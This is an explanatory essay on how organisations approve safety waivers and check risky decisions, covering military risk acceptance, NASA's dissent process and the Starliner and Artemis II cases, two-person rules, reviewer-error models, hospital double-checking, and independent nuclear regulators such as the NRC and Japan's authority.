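Under NASA's rule, a waiver goes to the level that set the requirement. In the US military, who must approve depends on the size of the risk. The military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, rates each hazard by how bad the resulting accident could be and how likely it is over the life of the equipment. Together, the ratings place the hazard in one of four risk levels. A 2013 Pentagon instruction, quoted in a briefing published by NDIA (2014), a US defence industry association, sets out who may accept each level. A representative of the people who will use the equipment must also formally agree to accept risks at the two highest levels (AcqNotes, *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document*).

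| Risk level | Example of a hazard at this level | Who accepts the risk | Must the users' representative agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | A fatal accident with a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 | Component acquisition executive, who heads buying for a whole military service | Yes |
| Serious | A fatal accident with a probability between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 1,000 | Program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes | Yes |
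| Medium | A fatal accident with a probability below 1 in 1 million | Program manager | No |
| Low | A minor injury with a probability between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 1,000 | Program manager | No |

The probabilities are the standard's example values. Grading saves senior officials from reading every request and stops a program manager from accepting the worst risks alone, but it also gives the manager a reason to want a lower estimate. Suppose a fault has a 2 in 1 million chance of killing someone. The risk is serious, so the program executive officer has to sign. If the manager's staff divide the fault into three separate hazards of equal probability, each falls below 1 in 1 million, and the manager can sign for all three even though the equipment is no safer. Someone outside the program needs to check both the estimate and how staff divided the hazards, or the program can effectively choose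 its own approver.

A more serious weakness is that seniority does not make an official independent of the schedule. The program manager, the program executive officer and the acquisition executive are all responsible for delivering equipment. A senior official may be responsible for a larger schedule than the person asking for the waiver, because a delay to one programme can hold up several others. Promotion can increase or decrease how much a person stands to lose from a delay relative to an accident. An executive with a dozen programmes may care little about a delay to one of them, but may care more than its own manager does if ministers or members of Congress ask about it.

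The users' representative is the only person in the table outside the acquisition chain, and represents the people an accident would injure. That makes the representative a real check, although soldiers waiting for better equipment may also be impatient to get it.

### How waivers pile up

Under both systems, reviewers judge requests one at a time, so they may not notice when the approved requests add up to a total risk nobody would have approved. The shuttle was flying with 3,233 standing waivers for critical items when Columbia was lost. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 missions, or about 1.5%. If the waived items had accounted for all of that risk and shared it equally, each would have added a risk of about 1 in 220,000 per flight, and hardly any reviewer would ground a spacecraft over a risk that small.

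Standing waivers, like the shuttle's many unreviewed ones, can also remain in force after the reasons for them no longer apply. NASA's safety standard allows a "fleet" waiver that covers many items of the same design, such as every rocket of one model, so a single decision can apply to vehicles not yet built.

Reviewing waivers more often does not necessarily help. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the records of the shuttle's boosters and described what she called the "normalization of deviance". When a flight returned with unexpected damage to the O-rings, engineers and managers would acknowledge the danger, analyse it, conclude that the risk was acceptable and launch again. Each time, they widened the range of damage they regarded as normal, and the next analysis started from that wider range. By 1985 they were accepting damage that would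 have alarmed them a few years earlier, although no single decision had looked like a large step.

Vaughan argued that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules and had not knowingly gambled with the crew to keep to the schedule. This challenges the case for an independent authority. Moving the decision to someone with no deadline should help if bad incentives caused the waivers. But if the group had sincerely come to see the damage as normal, an independent official who sat through the same reviews for years might have come to see it that way too. Both explanations could be true, since people under pressure may accept a reassuring analysis more readily. Still, Vaughan's account suggests that an authority also needs people who have not seen the earlier approvals, and a record of the original requirement.

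### Expiry dates, caps and combined risk

The simplest remedy is to make waivers expire. NASA's form for safety waivers has a field for how long the waiver will last, such as until launch or until a given month. NASA's software engineering handbook says waivers are not permanent, because a later mission may reuse the software for something more critical. In the US military, according to NDIA, an acceptance of risk is valid only for a particular equipment configuration and particular operating conditions, and someone has to accept the risk again if accident reports or other data show that it has changed.

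When a waiver expires, someone has to decide whether to renew it, but that decision may be no better than the last. Lawrence Mulloy waived the O-ring launch constraint for six flights in a row, issuing a separate waiver for each. An organisation could require new evidence for each renewal and send each request to a more senior manager than the last. Under that rule, the O-ring waivers would have reached the head of the shuttle programme by about the third flight, and he would at least have known that the constraint existed.

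Another option is to cap the number of open waivers. A cap is easy to check and forces a project that has reached it to fix an old fault before adding a new exception. But it counts a missing label the same as a weak fuel tank, and projects can get round it by putting several exceptions into one request. They can also ask to change the requirement itself, which NASA's form offers as a type of request. Once the requirement is lowered, the project no longer needs a waiver.

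A limit on combined risk deals with the underlying problem more directly. If separate faults have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on of causing an accident, and the faults are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

When the probabilities are small, P is roughly their sum. Forty waivers that each carry a 0.01% risk give a total risk of about 0.4%. An organisation with a limit of 0.2% per flight would have to refuse half of them, even though each one uses only a twentieth of the limit.

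This calculation requires accurate inputs and assumes that faults are independent, which is wrong when they share a cause. Suppose a joint has two seals and each has a 1% chance of failing on a flight. If the failures are independent, both seals will fail on about one flight in 10,000. If cold weather stiffens both seals at once, they may fail together on nearly one flight in 100. Someone therefore has to review the waivers as a group to find those that a single event could turn into an accident.

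### How a dissenting opinion moves up

A project requests a waiver when it wants relief from a requirement, while someone who thinks a decision is wrong can submit a *dissenting opinion*, even on matters that no requirement covers. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* (2007) lets people agree with a decision, disagree but fully support it, or disagree and formally dissent. A dissent needs a sound technical reason, not just a preference for another design. The dissenter must also ask for a recorded decision and consider the issue important enough to raise with higher management.

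The dissenter and the decision-maker then write a memorandum together. It defines the issue, lists the facts they agree on, and gives each side's reasoning and recommendation. A representative of each side approves the text. According to NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQ's*, other programmes had found that writing a dispute down made it less personal and often settled it before it went further. If there is no time for a memorandum, both sides can present the case orally, with all affected organisations present.

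A dispute goes to the next level of management, and the level above that is told about it. A dispute between a project and a technical authority goes up both chains of command at once. For example, a dispute between a project manager and the project's chief engineer would go to their superiors, then to the head of the mission directorate and NASA's chief engineer, and finally to the associate administrator and the administrator. Managers record their decision and send it to the dissenter, who can appeal at each stage.

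Notifying the second level addresses one of the failures before the Challenger accident, when Stanley Reinartz decided not to tell the head of the shuttle programme about the argument over the O-rings. The 2007 rules would have barred him from withholding a formal dissent. But someone would still have had to file one, late in the evening and against a customer's wishes.

According to NASA's slides, a project manager may "proceed at risk" while a technical authority's dissent is unresolved, after telling the next level of both chains. This is often sensible for a design decision, because engineers can undo the work if the dissenter wins, but they cannot undo a launch. In an extreme case, the chief of safety can separately order a project to suspend work. The dissent process does not limit that power, but the person with the concern has to persuade the chief to use it.

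Every dispute that nobody settles lower down goes to a common superior who answers for both safety and schedule. This is partly a strength, because someone has to weigh delay against risk, and the head of an agency bears more of the consequences of both than anyone below. But an administrator may serve for only a few years. A missed launch date will probably fall within that time, while the consequences of a risk that continues over many flights may fall on a successor. The administrator also depends on what the two chains report. A technical authority can refuse to approve a waiver, but the administrator can overrule that refusal on appeal.

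### Starliner's return without its crew

Boeing's Starliner capsule carried Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the International Space Station in June 2024 on its first flight with a crew. As it approached the station, five of its thrusters failed and it temporarily lost full control of its movement. Controllers and the crew recovered four of the thrusters, and the capsule docked. The flight should have lasted eight to fourteen days. NASA then had to decide whether the two astronauts should come home in Starliner or wait for a SpaceX capsule.

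NASA's Commercial Crew Program, which managed the contract with Boeing, leaned towards bringing the astronauts home in Starliner. The space station programme, the flight operations staff and the technical authorities had doubts. *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, by the management scholar Roberto (2026), reproduces passages from the investigation NASA later commissioned. The investigation found that these groups felt Commercial Crew undervalued or ignored their views. One interviewee recalled colleagues asking, "Why bother? He's driving in one direction and that's what he wants." It took what the investigators called "governance intervention" to ensure more data analysis before the final decision.

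*We failed them* (The Space Review, 2026) reported that some participants also felt NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. The same reversal of the burden of proof had preceded both shuttle accidents. It was also unclear who would decide. The investigators found that the roles of the two NASA programmes and Boeing overlapped, and they described meetings without published agendas that people attended in case the big decision came up. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, NASA's outside safety advisers, thought that declaring a mishap or a serious close call soon after docking would have clarified who had authority.

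On 24 August 2024, NASA decided at an agency-wide flight readiness review to return Starliner without its crew. NASA had explained beforehand that managers hear and reconcile any formal dissents at this meeting. Ken Bowersox, head of the directorate responsible for space operations, chaired it. According to NASASpaceflight's *Boeing Starliner returning without crew* (2024), all the NASA organisations polled favoured returning the spacecraft empty, and administrator Bill Nelson made the final decision. NASA still did not understand the physics of the thruster failures well enough to predict how the thrusters would behave during descent. It could not keep studying the problem indefinitely because, as SpaceNews reported, it needed the docking port for the next crew.

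The common superior chose safety in this case, although the decision considerably harmed the programme. But he had an alternative that NASA's managers lacked before Challenger, because the astronauts could stay on the station and come home in a SpaceX capsule. The investigators heard that some of the managers working on Starliner had worked on the shuttle, which often had no such alternative, and may have assumed that they had to accept the risk.

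Starliner landed safely in September. During the descent a thruster on the crew module failed, leaving no spare for one direction of control. If the remaining thruster had also failed, anyone on board would have died. This only partly supports the decision to return the capsule without a crew, because a crew would have survived the actual flight, and the failed thruster was not one of the service module thrusters that engineers had argued about all summer. The stronger argument for caution was that the capsule had faults nobody understood, and these turned out to affect more than one system.

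The decision to launch is harder to defend. Thrusters had also failed on both of Starliner's uncrewed test flights, and tests before the first of those flights had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than they were qualified to withstand. Isaacman, who became administrator in December 2025, said that investigations of the earlier flights had often stopped before finding the cause and had sometimes accepted a failure as unexplained. NASA accepted the thruster risk for the crewed flight without resolving the heating problem. This closely resembles the pattern Vaughan described, and it happened under the technical authority system NASA created after Columbia.

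Part of the explanation is that NASA had taken a hands-off approach to the contract and lacked detailed information about the capsule. SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026) also reports that the propulsion system had never had the required protection against two failures during the burn that brings the capsule out of orbit. The flaw dated from early development, but nobody identified it until shortly before the crewed launch, so the waiver system could not have examined it earlier.

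The programme had incentives beyond meeting a launch date. NASA wanted two companies able to carry astronauts, and another failure might have left it with one. In its February announcement of the findings, NASA (2026) quoted Isaacman as saying that this goal had influenced engineering and operational decisions, especially during and immediately after the mission. He classified the flight as a Type A mishap, the agency's most serious category, and promised to hold leaders accountable. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) reported that he put the cost to the government at about $200 million. He said that NASA would not fly another crew on Starliner until engineers had found and corrected the technical causes.

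### Artemis II's heat shield

NASA went ahead in a second recent dispute, over the heat shield on its Orion capsules. In 2022 an Orion flew around the Moon without a crew on Artemis I, and NASA's inspector general counted more than 100 places where charred material had broken away from its shield. The capsule for Artemis II, which would carry four astronauts around the Moon, already had a similar shield attached, and replacing it would have caused a long delay.

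After about two years of tests, engineers concluded that gas had built up inside the shield. Orion had dipped into the atmosphere, risen and then descended again. Between the two periods of strongest heating, the material kept producing gas, but its outer layer was not porous enough to release it, and the pressure cracked that layer. A separate review team agreed about the cause. In December 2024 Nelson announced that NASA would keep the shield and change the capsule's path to reduce the time in which gas could build up.

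Charles Camarda, a former astronaut who had researched heat shields at NASA, publicly opposed the decision. He argued that the agency did not understand the cracking well enough to predict it, so it could not be sure the new path was safe. In January 2026 Isaacman invited Camarda and other critics to review the evidence with NASA's engineers. Another former astronaut, Danny Olivas, came to accept the case for flying, but Camarda did not. Isaacman said he had full confidence in the shield. Camarda had left NASA by then, so he had no formal right of appeal and depended on the administrator's willingness to hear him.

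Artemis II flew in April 2026, and its crew returned safely. That alone says little about whether the heat shield was safe, because a shield with a 5% chance of failing would also have brought them home 19 times out of 20. NASA's first inspections are better evidence. They found much less missing material than after Artemis I, as expected if the engineers' explanation was right. Shuttle managers had accepted foam strikes mostly by repeating earlier arguments for flying. For Artemis II, NASA proposed a cause for the missing material, changed the flight accordingly and made a prediction that inspections could have disproved.

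## Two-person rules

A NASA safety waiver needs two signatures, one from a technical authority and one from a manager on the project's side. Many other organisations use a *two-person rule*, which requires two authorised people to act or approve before an action can go ahead. The second person does not have to be senior to the first or work for a different office, so organisations can apply the rule to routine work they would not send to headquarters. The US military applies one of the strictest versions to nuclear weapons.

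### Nuclear weapons

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorised people to be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a safety rule for that weapon system specifically allows an exception. Both must know the safety and security requirements and be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised step in the task. A guard who watches a technician work on a warhead without knowing what the technician should be doing cannot serve as the second person.

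The US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) applied the two-person rule in areas it called *no-lone zones*. Both members of a team had to be trained in nuclear safety, certified under a programme that screens people for reliability, and assigned to the task. A unit had to report a violation whenever a person alone in a zone could have tampered with or damaged a weapon, even if that person had done nothing. But someone could step out of sight, for instance into a lavatory inside the zone, if nothing there gave access to the weapon.

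The Air Force also restricted who could pair with whom. Two people with only interim reliability certification could not form a team. Those who controlled entry to a zone could not pair with anyone inside it, and those who stored the tamper-evident seals could not be responsible for installing them. The Department of Defense's later instruction, *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), bars anyone with access to "Sigma 14" information from two-person teams that might reach a weapon. Sigma 14 is the Energy Department's category for information on how to defeat a weapon's protections against unauthorised use. A partner would probably struggle to notice sabotage by someone who knew those methods.

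Some versions of the rule depend less on the second person's alertness. According to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*, a launch from an American missile silo requires two keys to be turned within a short interval, and the locks are too far apart for one person to reach both in time.

The Air Force let crews depart from the rule when an emergency immediately threatened people's safety or a weapon's security, and specified that war-plan exercises did not count as emergencies. This exception would not have covered a missed deadline, and it was narrower than NASA's shortcut for urgent waivers, which also covers operational constraints.

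The rule applies to the people who handle nuclear weapons and carry out orders, but not to the decision to use the weapons, which US policy leaves to the president alone. The second person on a nuclear team checks a colleague's actions against a written procedure. A second person asked to approve a safety waiver has a harder job, because the waiver would allow a departure from the written requirement, and two competent people can disagree about whether that is safe.

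The United States has never had an unauthorised nuclear detonation. Coded locks, guards and personnel screening also protect the weapons, so this record cannot show how much the two-person rule contributes.

### Computer systems

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder made the same idea a principle of computer security, which they called *separation of privilege*. They argued that a lock needing two keys is more robust than one needing a single key, because different people, programs or organisations can hold the keys, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it.

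The US standards agency NIST calls its version *dual authorisation*. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue used across the US government, lists it as an option for powerful commands, changes to a system's configuration and the protection of audit records. For configuration changes, the control *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change* calls for two people with enough skill to judge whether a proposed change correctly implements the approved one. Both are accountable for the result. NIST also suggests rotating the duty among staff to make collusion harder.

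Requiring a second approval can be dangerous when someone needs to act at once. In *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, NIST tells organisations to consider this risk where public safety or the environment depends on an immediate response. One solution is to require two people to remove a safeguard but only one to apply it. One operator could then shut down a failing plant but would need a colleague's agreement to restart it.

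Many software teams apply a two-person rule to their code. The system that stores the code blocks each change until someone other than its author has approved it. This stops one person from quietly inserting a fault, provided that the author cannot edit the change after approval, approve it from a second account or switch the requirement off. An administrator who can do any of these can still insert a fault alone. Even when nobody can bypass the rule, the reviewer may make the same mistake as the author, because reviewers normally see the author's solution and explanation before thinking about the problem themselves.

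### How much a second approval helps

Two economists, Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, compared organisations in which two fallible people must both approve a project with organisations in which either can approve it. They developed the model further in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). Suppose each reviewer approves an unsound request with probability p and refuses a sound one with probability q. If both must approve and their mistakes are independent, then

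Probability of approving an unsound request = p²

Probability of refusing a sound request = 1 − (1 − q)²

Suppose each reviewer independently approves p = 5% of unsound requests and refuses q = 10% of sound ones. If both must approve, the pair lets through only 0.25% of unsound requests, one-twentieth as many as a single reviewer would. But both reviewers approve a sound request only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so the pair refuses 19% of sound requests.

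If either reviewer's approval is enough, the pair approves more unsound requests (9.75%) and refuses fewer sound ones (1%). An organisation can end up with this arrangement by accident if a project that has been refused can keep asking other reviewers until one agrees. NASA's rule that a project gets one binding answer prevents this.

Sah and Stiglitz also worked out when it is better to require both approvals. Let s be the share of requests that are sound, G the gain from approving a sound one and H the harm from approving an unsound one. Requiring both approvals does better than relying on one reviewer if

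(1 − s) × H × p(1 − p) > s × G × q(1 − q)

The left side is the harm the second reviewer prevents, and the right side is the value of the sound requests they wrongly refuse. If 90% of requests are sound, and p and q are as before, H must be more than about 17 times G. Suppose a sound waiver avoids a $10 million delay, while an unsound one avoids the same delay but carries a 4% risk of a $5 billion accident. The unsound waiver has a net expected cost of $190 million, or 19 times the gain from a sound one, so the second review is barely worth having. If the accident risk were 2%, the ratio would be 9, and the organisation would do better with one reviewer even if the second reviewer's time were free.

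These results assume that the reviewers make unrelated mistakes. In practice they may have read the same misleading test report, trained under the same teacher or relied on the same software, and two copies of one AI model would probably share most of their blind spots. Suppose a fraction β of each reviewer's wrong approvals comes from causes that affect both at once. The probability that both approve an unsound request is then approximately

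βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 5% and β = 0.2, this is 1% + 0.16% = 1.16%, more than four times the figure for independent reviewers. A third reviewer with the same blind spots would reduce it only to about 1.01%, because adding reviewers does not reduce the shared 1%. The table assumes that wrong refusals remain independent.

| Approval rule | Unsound requests approved, independent mistakes | Unsound requests approved, one fifth of mistakes shared | Sound requests refused |
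|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Either of two may approve | 9.75% | 8.84% | 1% |
| Both of two must approve | 0.25% | 1.16% | 19% |
| All of three must approve | 0.01% | 1.01% | 27% |

Under these assumptions the third reviewer adds eight percentage points of wrong refusals and catches almost nothing. Shared mistakes also raise the ratio of H to G needed to justify a second reviewer from 17 to about 21, so the 4% waiver above would no longer warrant one. An organisation that can fund one more reviewer should therefore look for someone who makes different mistakes, even if they are somewhat less accurate.

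Sah and Stiglitz showed that a larger group can reduce both kinds of error. If two independent pairs review a request and approval from either pair is enough, they approve about 0.5% of unsound requests and refuse 3.6% of sound ones. Both rates are lower than a single reviewer's. An appeal to a fresh pair of reviewers would work the same way, but it takes up to four people's time and gives the requester a second chance to benefit from a mistake.

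People may also check less carefully when they know someone else will check. If one reviewer working alone approves 5% of unsound requests, two reviewers who make independent mistakes still do better as long as each approves fewer than about 22%, since 0.22 × 0.22 is roughly 5%. If they share a fifth of their mistakes, the limit falls to about 16%. This leaves a fair margin for less careful checking, but not for a second reviewer who signs without looking. The organisation then has only the first reviewer's judgment, and the first reviewer may have been less careful because they were relying on the second.

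### Double-checking medicines

Most measurements of two-person checks come from hospitals, where many nurses must have a colleague check a medicine before giving it to a patient. In an *independent* check, the second nurse works out the dose from the prescription without knowing the first nurse's answer, and then the two compare results. In a *primed* check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for example by saying "this should be five millilitres, can you check it?"

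In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), Koyama, Maddox and colleagues reviewed thirteen studies that had measured either the effect of double-checking on errors or how often staff did it. They rated three as good quality. One of those found fewer errors with double-checking, another found no significant difference, and the third measured only whether nurses followed the policy. None of the thirteen measured harm to patients.

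The largest trial in the review, published in 1992, covered 129,234 doses on three wards of an Australian geriatric unit. Nurses made 2.12 recorded errors per 1,000 doses with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking, so the second nurse prevented about one recorded error in every 1,160 doses. But the trial counted only errors found in patients' charts and voluntary incident reports. Other studies have found errors in 20% to 25% of doses. Even allowing for different definitions of an error, the trial probably missed most errors, and nobody knows whether double-checking would have prevented those at the same rate.

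Two smaller studies reported larger effects. In Finland, observers watched nurses give 1,058 doses and found that the odds of an error were 56% lower when two nurses had checked. But the nurses were not randomly assigned to double-check, so they may have done it more often on calmer shifts or with simpler medicines.

The other study randomly assigned 43 pairs of nurses to check drugs alone or double-check them while treating a simulated patient, and planted two errors for them to find. A wrong dose got past 91% of the nurses who checked alone and 67% of those who double-checked. A wrong drug got past 46% of those who checked alone and none of those who double-checked. If a nurse working alone catches a wrong dose 9% of the time, two independent nurses should catch it about 17% of the time, but these pairs caught it 33% of the time. With so few pairs, the difference could be due to chance.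 The double-checking group also handled a different drug, insulin, and nurses may take more care with it. Even with double-checking, two thirds of the wrong doses got through, because a second check adds little when most people would miss the error.

Koyama and colleagues found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors. A later review, *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses*, cited them as having found it ineffective, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices argued in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them* that hospitals should still use independent checks selectively. This seems reasonable for the most dangerous drugs, since the studies were far too small to show whether checks prevent rare fatal errors. That reasoning is weaker support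 for checking every dose, which takes nursing time that might prevent more harm elsewhere.

One of the main gaps in this research was that few studies had recorded whether the checks were independent. Johanna Westbrook led a study to address this. In Westbrook, Li and colleagues' *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a Sydney children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. Hospital policy required double-checking for 3,563 of these doses. According to PCHSS's *Let me double check. Or, maybe, let me not…*, a summary from Westbrook's research centre, nurses checked only about 1% of those doses independently.

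Most nurses followed the policy, but nearly all their checks were primed. Primed checks had no measurable advantage over single checks in the number or severity of errors. This is good evidence against the hospital's way of double-checking but almost no evidence about independent checks, because the observers saw only about 36 of them among the doses that required a double-check.

For the other 1,577 doses, the policy did not require a second nurse, but some nurses asked for one anyway. Westbrook and colleagues found that errors were less common and less serious when they did. Nurses who ask for a check may have a specific doubt, which gives the second nurse something to look for. They may also be more careful than their colleagues. The study cannot separate these explanations, but either would suggest that making the check compulsory would not bring the same benefit.

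A compulsory check may achieve so little partly because staff skip parts of it. Observers watched nurses give 2,000 doses at a British children's hospital, one of the sites in Koyama's review, where policy required double-checking for every drug. The nurses double-checked eleven of the fifteen steps at least 90% of the time, but they double-checked the dose calculation only 30% of the time, even though an independent second answer would seem most useful there. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation, staff performed a median of one of the seven items in the double-check.

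Completing every step of the double-check would not have caught every error. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that staff made before the double-check and could have caught during it, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses had checked the mistaken step together and still missed the error.

*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a systematic review, lists frequent interruptions, high workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the main obstacles to double-checking. It also cautions that a completed record does not prove that anyone made an independent check. A hospital that counts signatures could report nearly perfect compliance while getting little more than a single check. Koyama and colleagues noted that junior nurses may also hesitate to correct senior ones. The second signature may then record only the first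 nurse's opinion.

### When both signatories face the same deadline

To apply these findings to waivers, an organisation could ask the second reviewer to assess the risk before seeing the project's estimate. This would repeat part of the analysis, but it would make the check more independent because the estimate could not prime the reviewer. It would also show where the two assessments differ, which can't be seen from two signatures on one form.

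Two managers who analyse a risk separately can still have the same incentives. The manager judged on schedule in the earlier example would waive a requirement at any risk below 4%, whereas the organisation should do so only below 0.2%. A second manager with the same incentives has the same 4% threshold. If both correctly estimate the risk at 1%, both will sign, and the organisation will take a risk it should have refused. In the formula above, β is close to 1 for decisions of this kind, however carefully each manager works.

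The four Thiokol managers who recommended launching Challenger were all under pressure from the same customer, so requiring another signature from the same management would probably not have changed the result. Letting the requester choose the second person creates a similar problem, because a reviewer known for being strict will soon receive few requests.

The second reviewer needs a different boss and budget from the first, as a NASA technical authority has, although a superior they share can still put pressure on both. A two-person rule is more useful against one person acting alone, as Lawrence Mulloy did with his six O-ring waivers. A second signer from his own office might well have approved each one. If he had needed a signature from outside the booster project, at least one other person would have had to read about the O-rings before each flight.

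## Regulators outside the organisation: nuclear power

Two reviewers with separate bosses and budgets can still answer to a superior who wants the work finished. Most governments try to avoid this in nuclear power by giving the veto to an agency outside the company that runs the plant. In the United States, nobody may build or operate a commercial reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It can also modify, suspend or revoke a licence, and in an urgent case it can order a shutdown before hearing the owner's objections.

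Such a refusal is harder to overturn than a technical authority's refusal at NASA, where the project can appeal to an administrator who also answers for the schedule. A company that loses at the NRC has to go to court, where judges consider whether the agency acted lawfully rather than the company's schedule. The company also has the burden of showing that the reactor would give the public adequate protection, so the NRC can refuse a licence when the evidence is inconclusive. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires, although it may do so for improvements beyond that level.

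### Separating safety from promotion

An agency outside the company can still want the company to succeed. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the US Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage civilian nuclear power and to keep it safe. By the early 1970s the commission was developing reactors, licensing them and funding the research into their safety. At hearings on emergency cooling systems in 1972 and 1973, critics revealed that some of the commission's own researchers doubted the evidence that the systems would work.

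Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety in January 1975 and had no duty to promote the industry. A separate agency took over reactor development and became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. Congress gave the NRC five commissioners with five-year terms, no more than three of them from one party. The president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

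The Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty in force since 1996, made this kind of separation an international rule. Under Article 8, each country must give its regulator adequate authority, competence, money and staff. The country must also ensure an "effective separation" between the regulator and any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. Countries report on their compliance at regular meetings and question one another's reports, but the treaty has no penalties. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, publishes a more detailed standard for governments, *GSR Part 1*. It requires regulators to be effectively independent in their safety decisions, free from undue political and economic pressure, and without other duties that conflict with safety.

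Governments have a lot of freedom to interpret words such as "effective". Until 2012, Japan kept its regulator inside a ministry that promoted nuclear power and maintained that the two were separate in practice.

### Japan's regulator before and after Fukushima

Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between the ministry's regulatory and promotional sides during their careers. An IAEA team that visited in 2007 judged the agency effectively independent but suggested that Japanese law should make its independence clearer.

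On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the electricity grid, and a tsunami then flooded most of its backup generators. Three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament set up an independent commission under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, which reported in July 2012 that the accident "could and should have been foreseen and prevented". It blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO.

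The commission found that by 2006 both TEPCO and the safety agency knew that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power, but the agency did not make TEPCO act. In the early 1990s, regulators had also decided that plants did not need to prepare for a long blackout, and had asked the utilities to draft the justification. The commission concluded that the utilities had captured their regulators, partly because the utilities knew more about the plants and partly because both sides feared that stricter rules would lead to lawsuits and shutdowns.

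It is hard to tell how much of this came from the agency's place in the ministry, because an agency elsewhere in government could also have depended on the utilities for information. But in 1988, when both countries were discussing the danger of a blackout, the NRC required American plants to prepare for one. This suggests that independence helped, although one difference between two countries cannot prove it.

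In September 2012 Japan replaced the agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority. Its five commissioners are appointed with parliament's consent, serve five-year terms, and can lose their posts only on grounds set out in law. The authority is attached to the environment ministry for administration, but the minister cannot direct its decisions. Under a "no-return rule", its staff are not supposed to go back to ministries that promote nuclear power. It can also require existing reactors to meet new safety standards, which its predecessor had no legal power to do. Most of its first staff came from the old agency.

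The authority has since refused requests that would have been easy to grant. In 2019 utilities asked for more time to build backup facilities that could control their reactors after a terrorist attack. The authority refused, and in March 2020 Kyushu Electric had to shut down a reactor at Sendai because it had missed the deadline. In November 2024 the authority refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because the rules required its owner to rule out an active fault beneath it, and the owner could not.

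The government has also taken back some control. Japanese law had limited reactors to 60 years of operation, but in 2023 parliament let the economy ministry approve longer periods by excluding time spent shut down. The authority kept responsibility for safety inspections of old reactors. It approved the new inspection rules by four votes to one, and one commissioner who voted in favour complained that an outside deadline had rushed the discussion.

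### Davis-Besse

The NRC had the legal independence that Japan's old agency lacked, yet in 2001 it gave way over a shutdown date. That spring, workers at one plant had found cracks running around nozzles, the tubes that carry control rods through a reactor's steel lid. If a crack went all the way round, the pressure inside could eject the nozzle, and the reactor would lose cooling water through the hole. The NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to check for cracks. *NRC Should Revoke FirstEnergy’s License for Davis-Besse Reactor*, by the campaign group Public Citizen, says the NRC set a deadline of 31 December 2001 for the plants it thought most at risk. One was Davis-Besse in Ohio, whose owner, FirstEnergy, asked to wait until the plant stopped for refuelling on 30 March 2002.

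NRC staff drafted an order requiring the plant to shut down by the end of December. FirstEnergy then offered to shut down on 16 February and to take precautions in the meantime, such as running the reactor slightly cooler. The staff accepted, and the NRC never issued the order. *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision*, by the campaign group NIRS, quotes the staff as writing that "sufficient information is available to justify operation" until 16 February.

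In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle found a cavity in the reactor's lid about as wide as a hand. Boric acid in the leaking cooling water had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held in the reactor's pressure, which it was not designed to do. NRC analysts later estimated that the lining could have lasted another two to thirteen months. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, describes this as the industry's most serious safety issue since the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979.

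The NRC's inspector general, Hubert Bell, investigated the delay. ENR, a construction industry magazine, reported his conclusion that staff had allowed it largely out of concern for what an early shutdown would cost FirstEnergy. He also concluded that the NRC seemed to require absolute proof of a safety problem before it would shut a plant, although the law let it act whenever it lacked reasonable assurance that the plant was safe. In his account, NRC staff had come to bear the burden of proof that the agency's rules placed on the owner.

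In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (2003), a reply signed by their chairman, Meserve, the five commissioners partly accepted one of the report's five findings and called the others "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". An NRC official had earlier told reporters for Ideastream's *Regulating the NRC* (2002) that the staff had considered only the safety of the nozzles, and that the agency would have shut the plant immediately if it had known about the hole. That is probably true but a weak defence, because the NRC could only have learned about the hole from the kind of inspection it had agreed to postpone.

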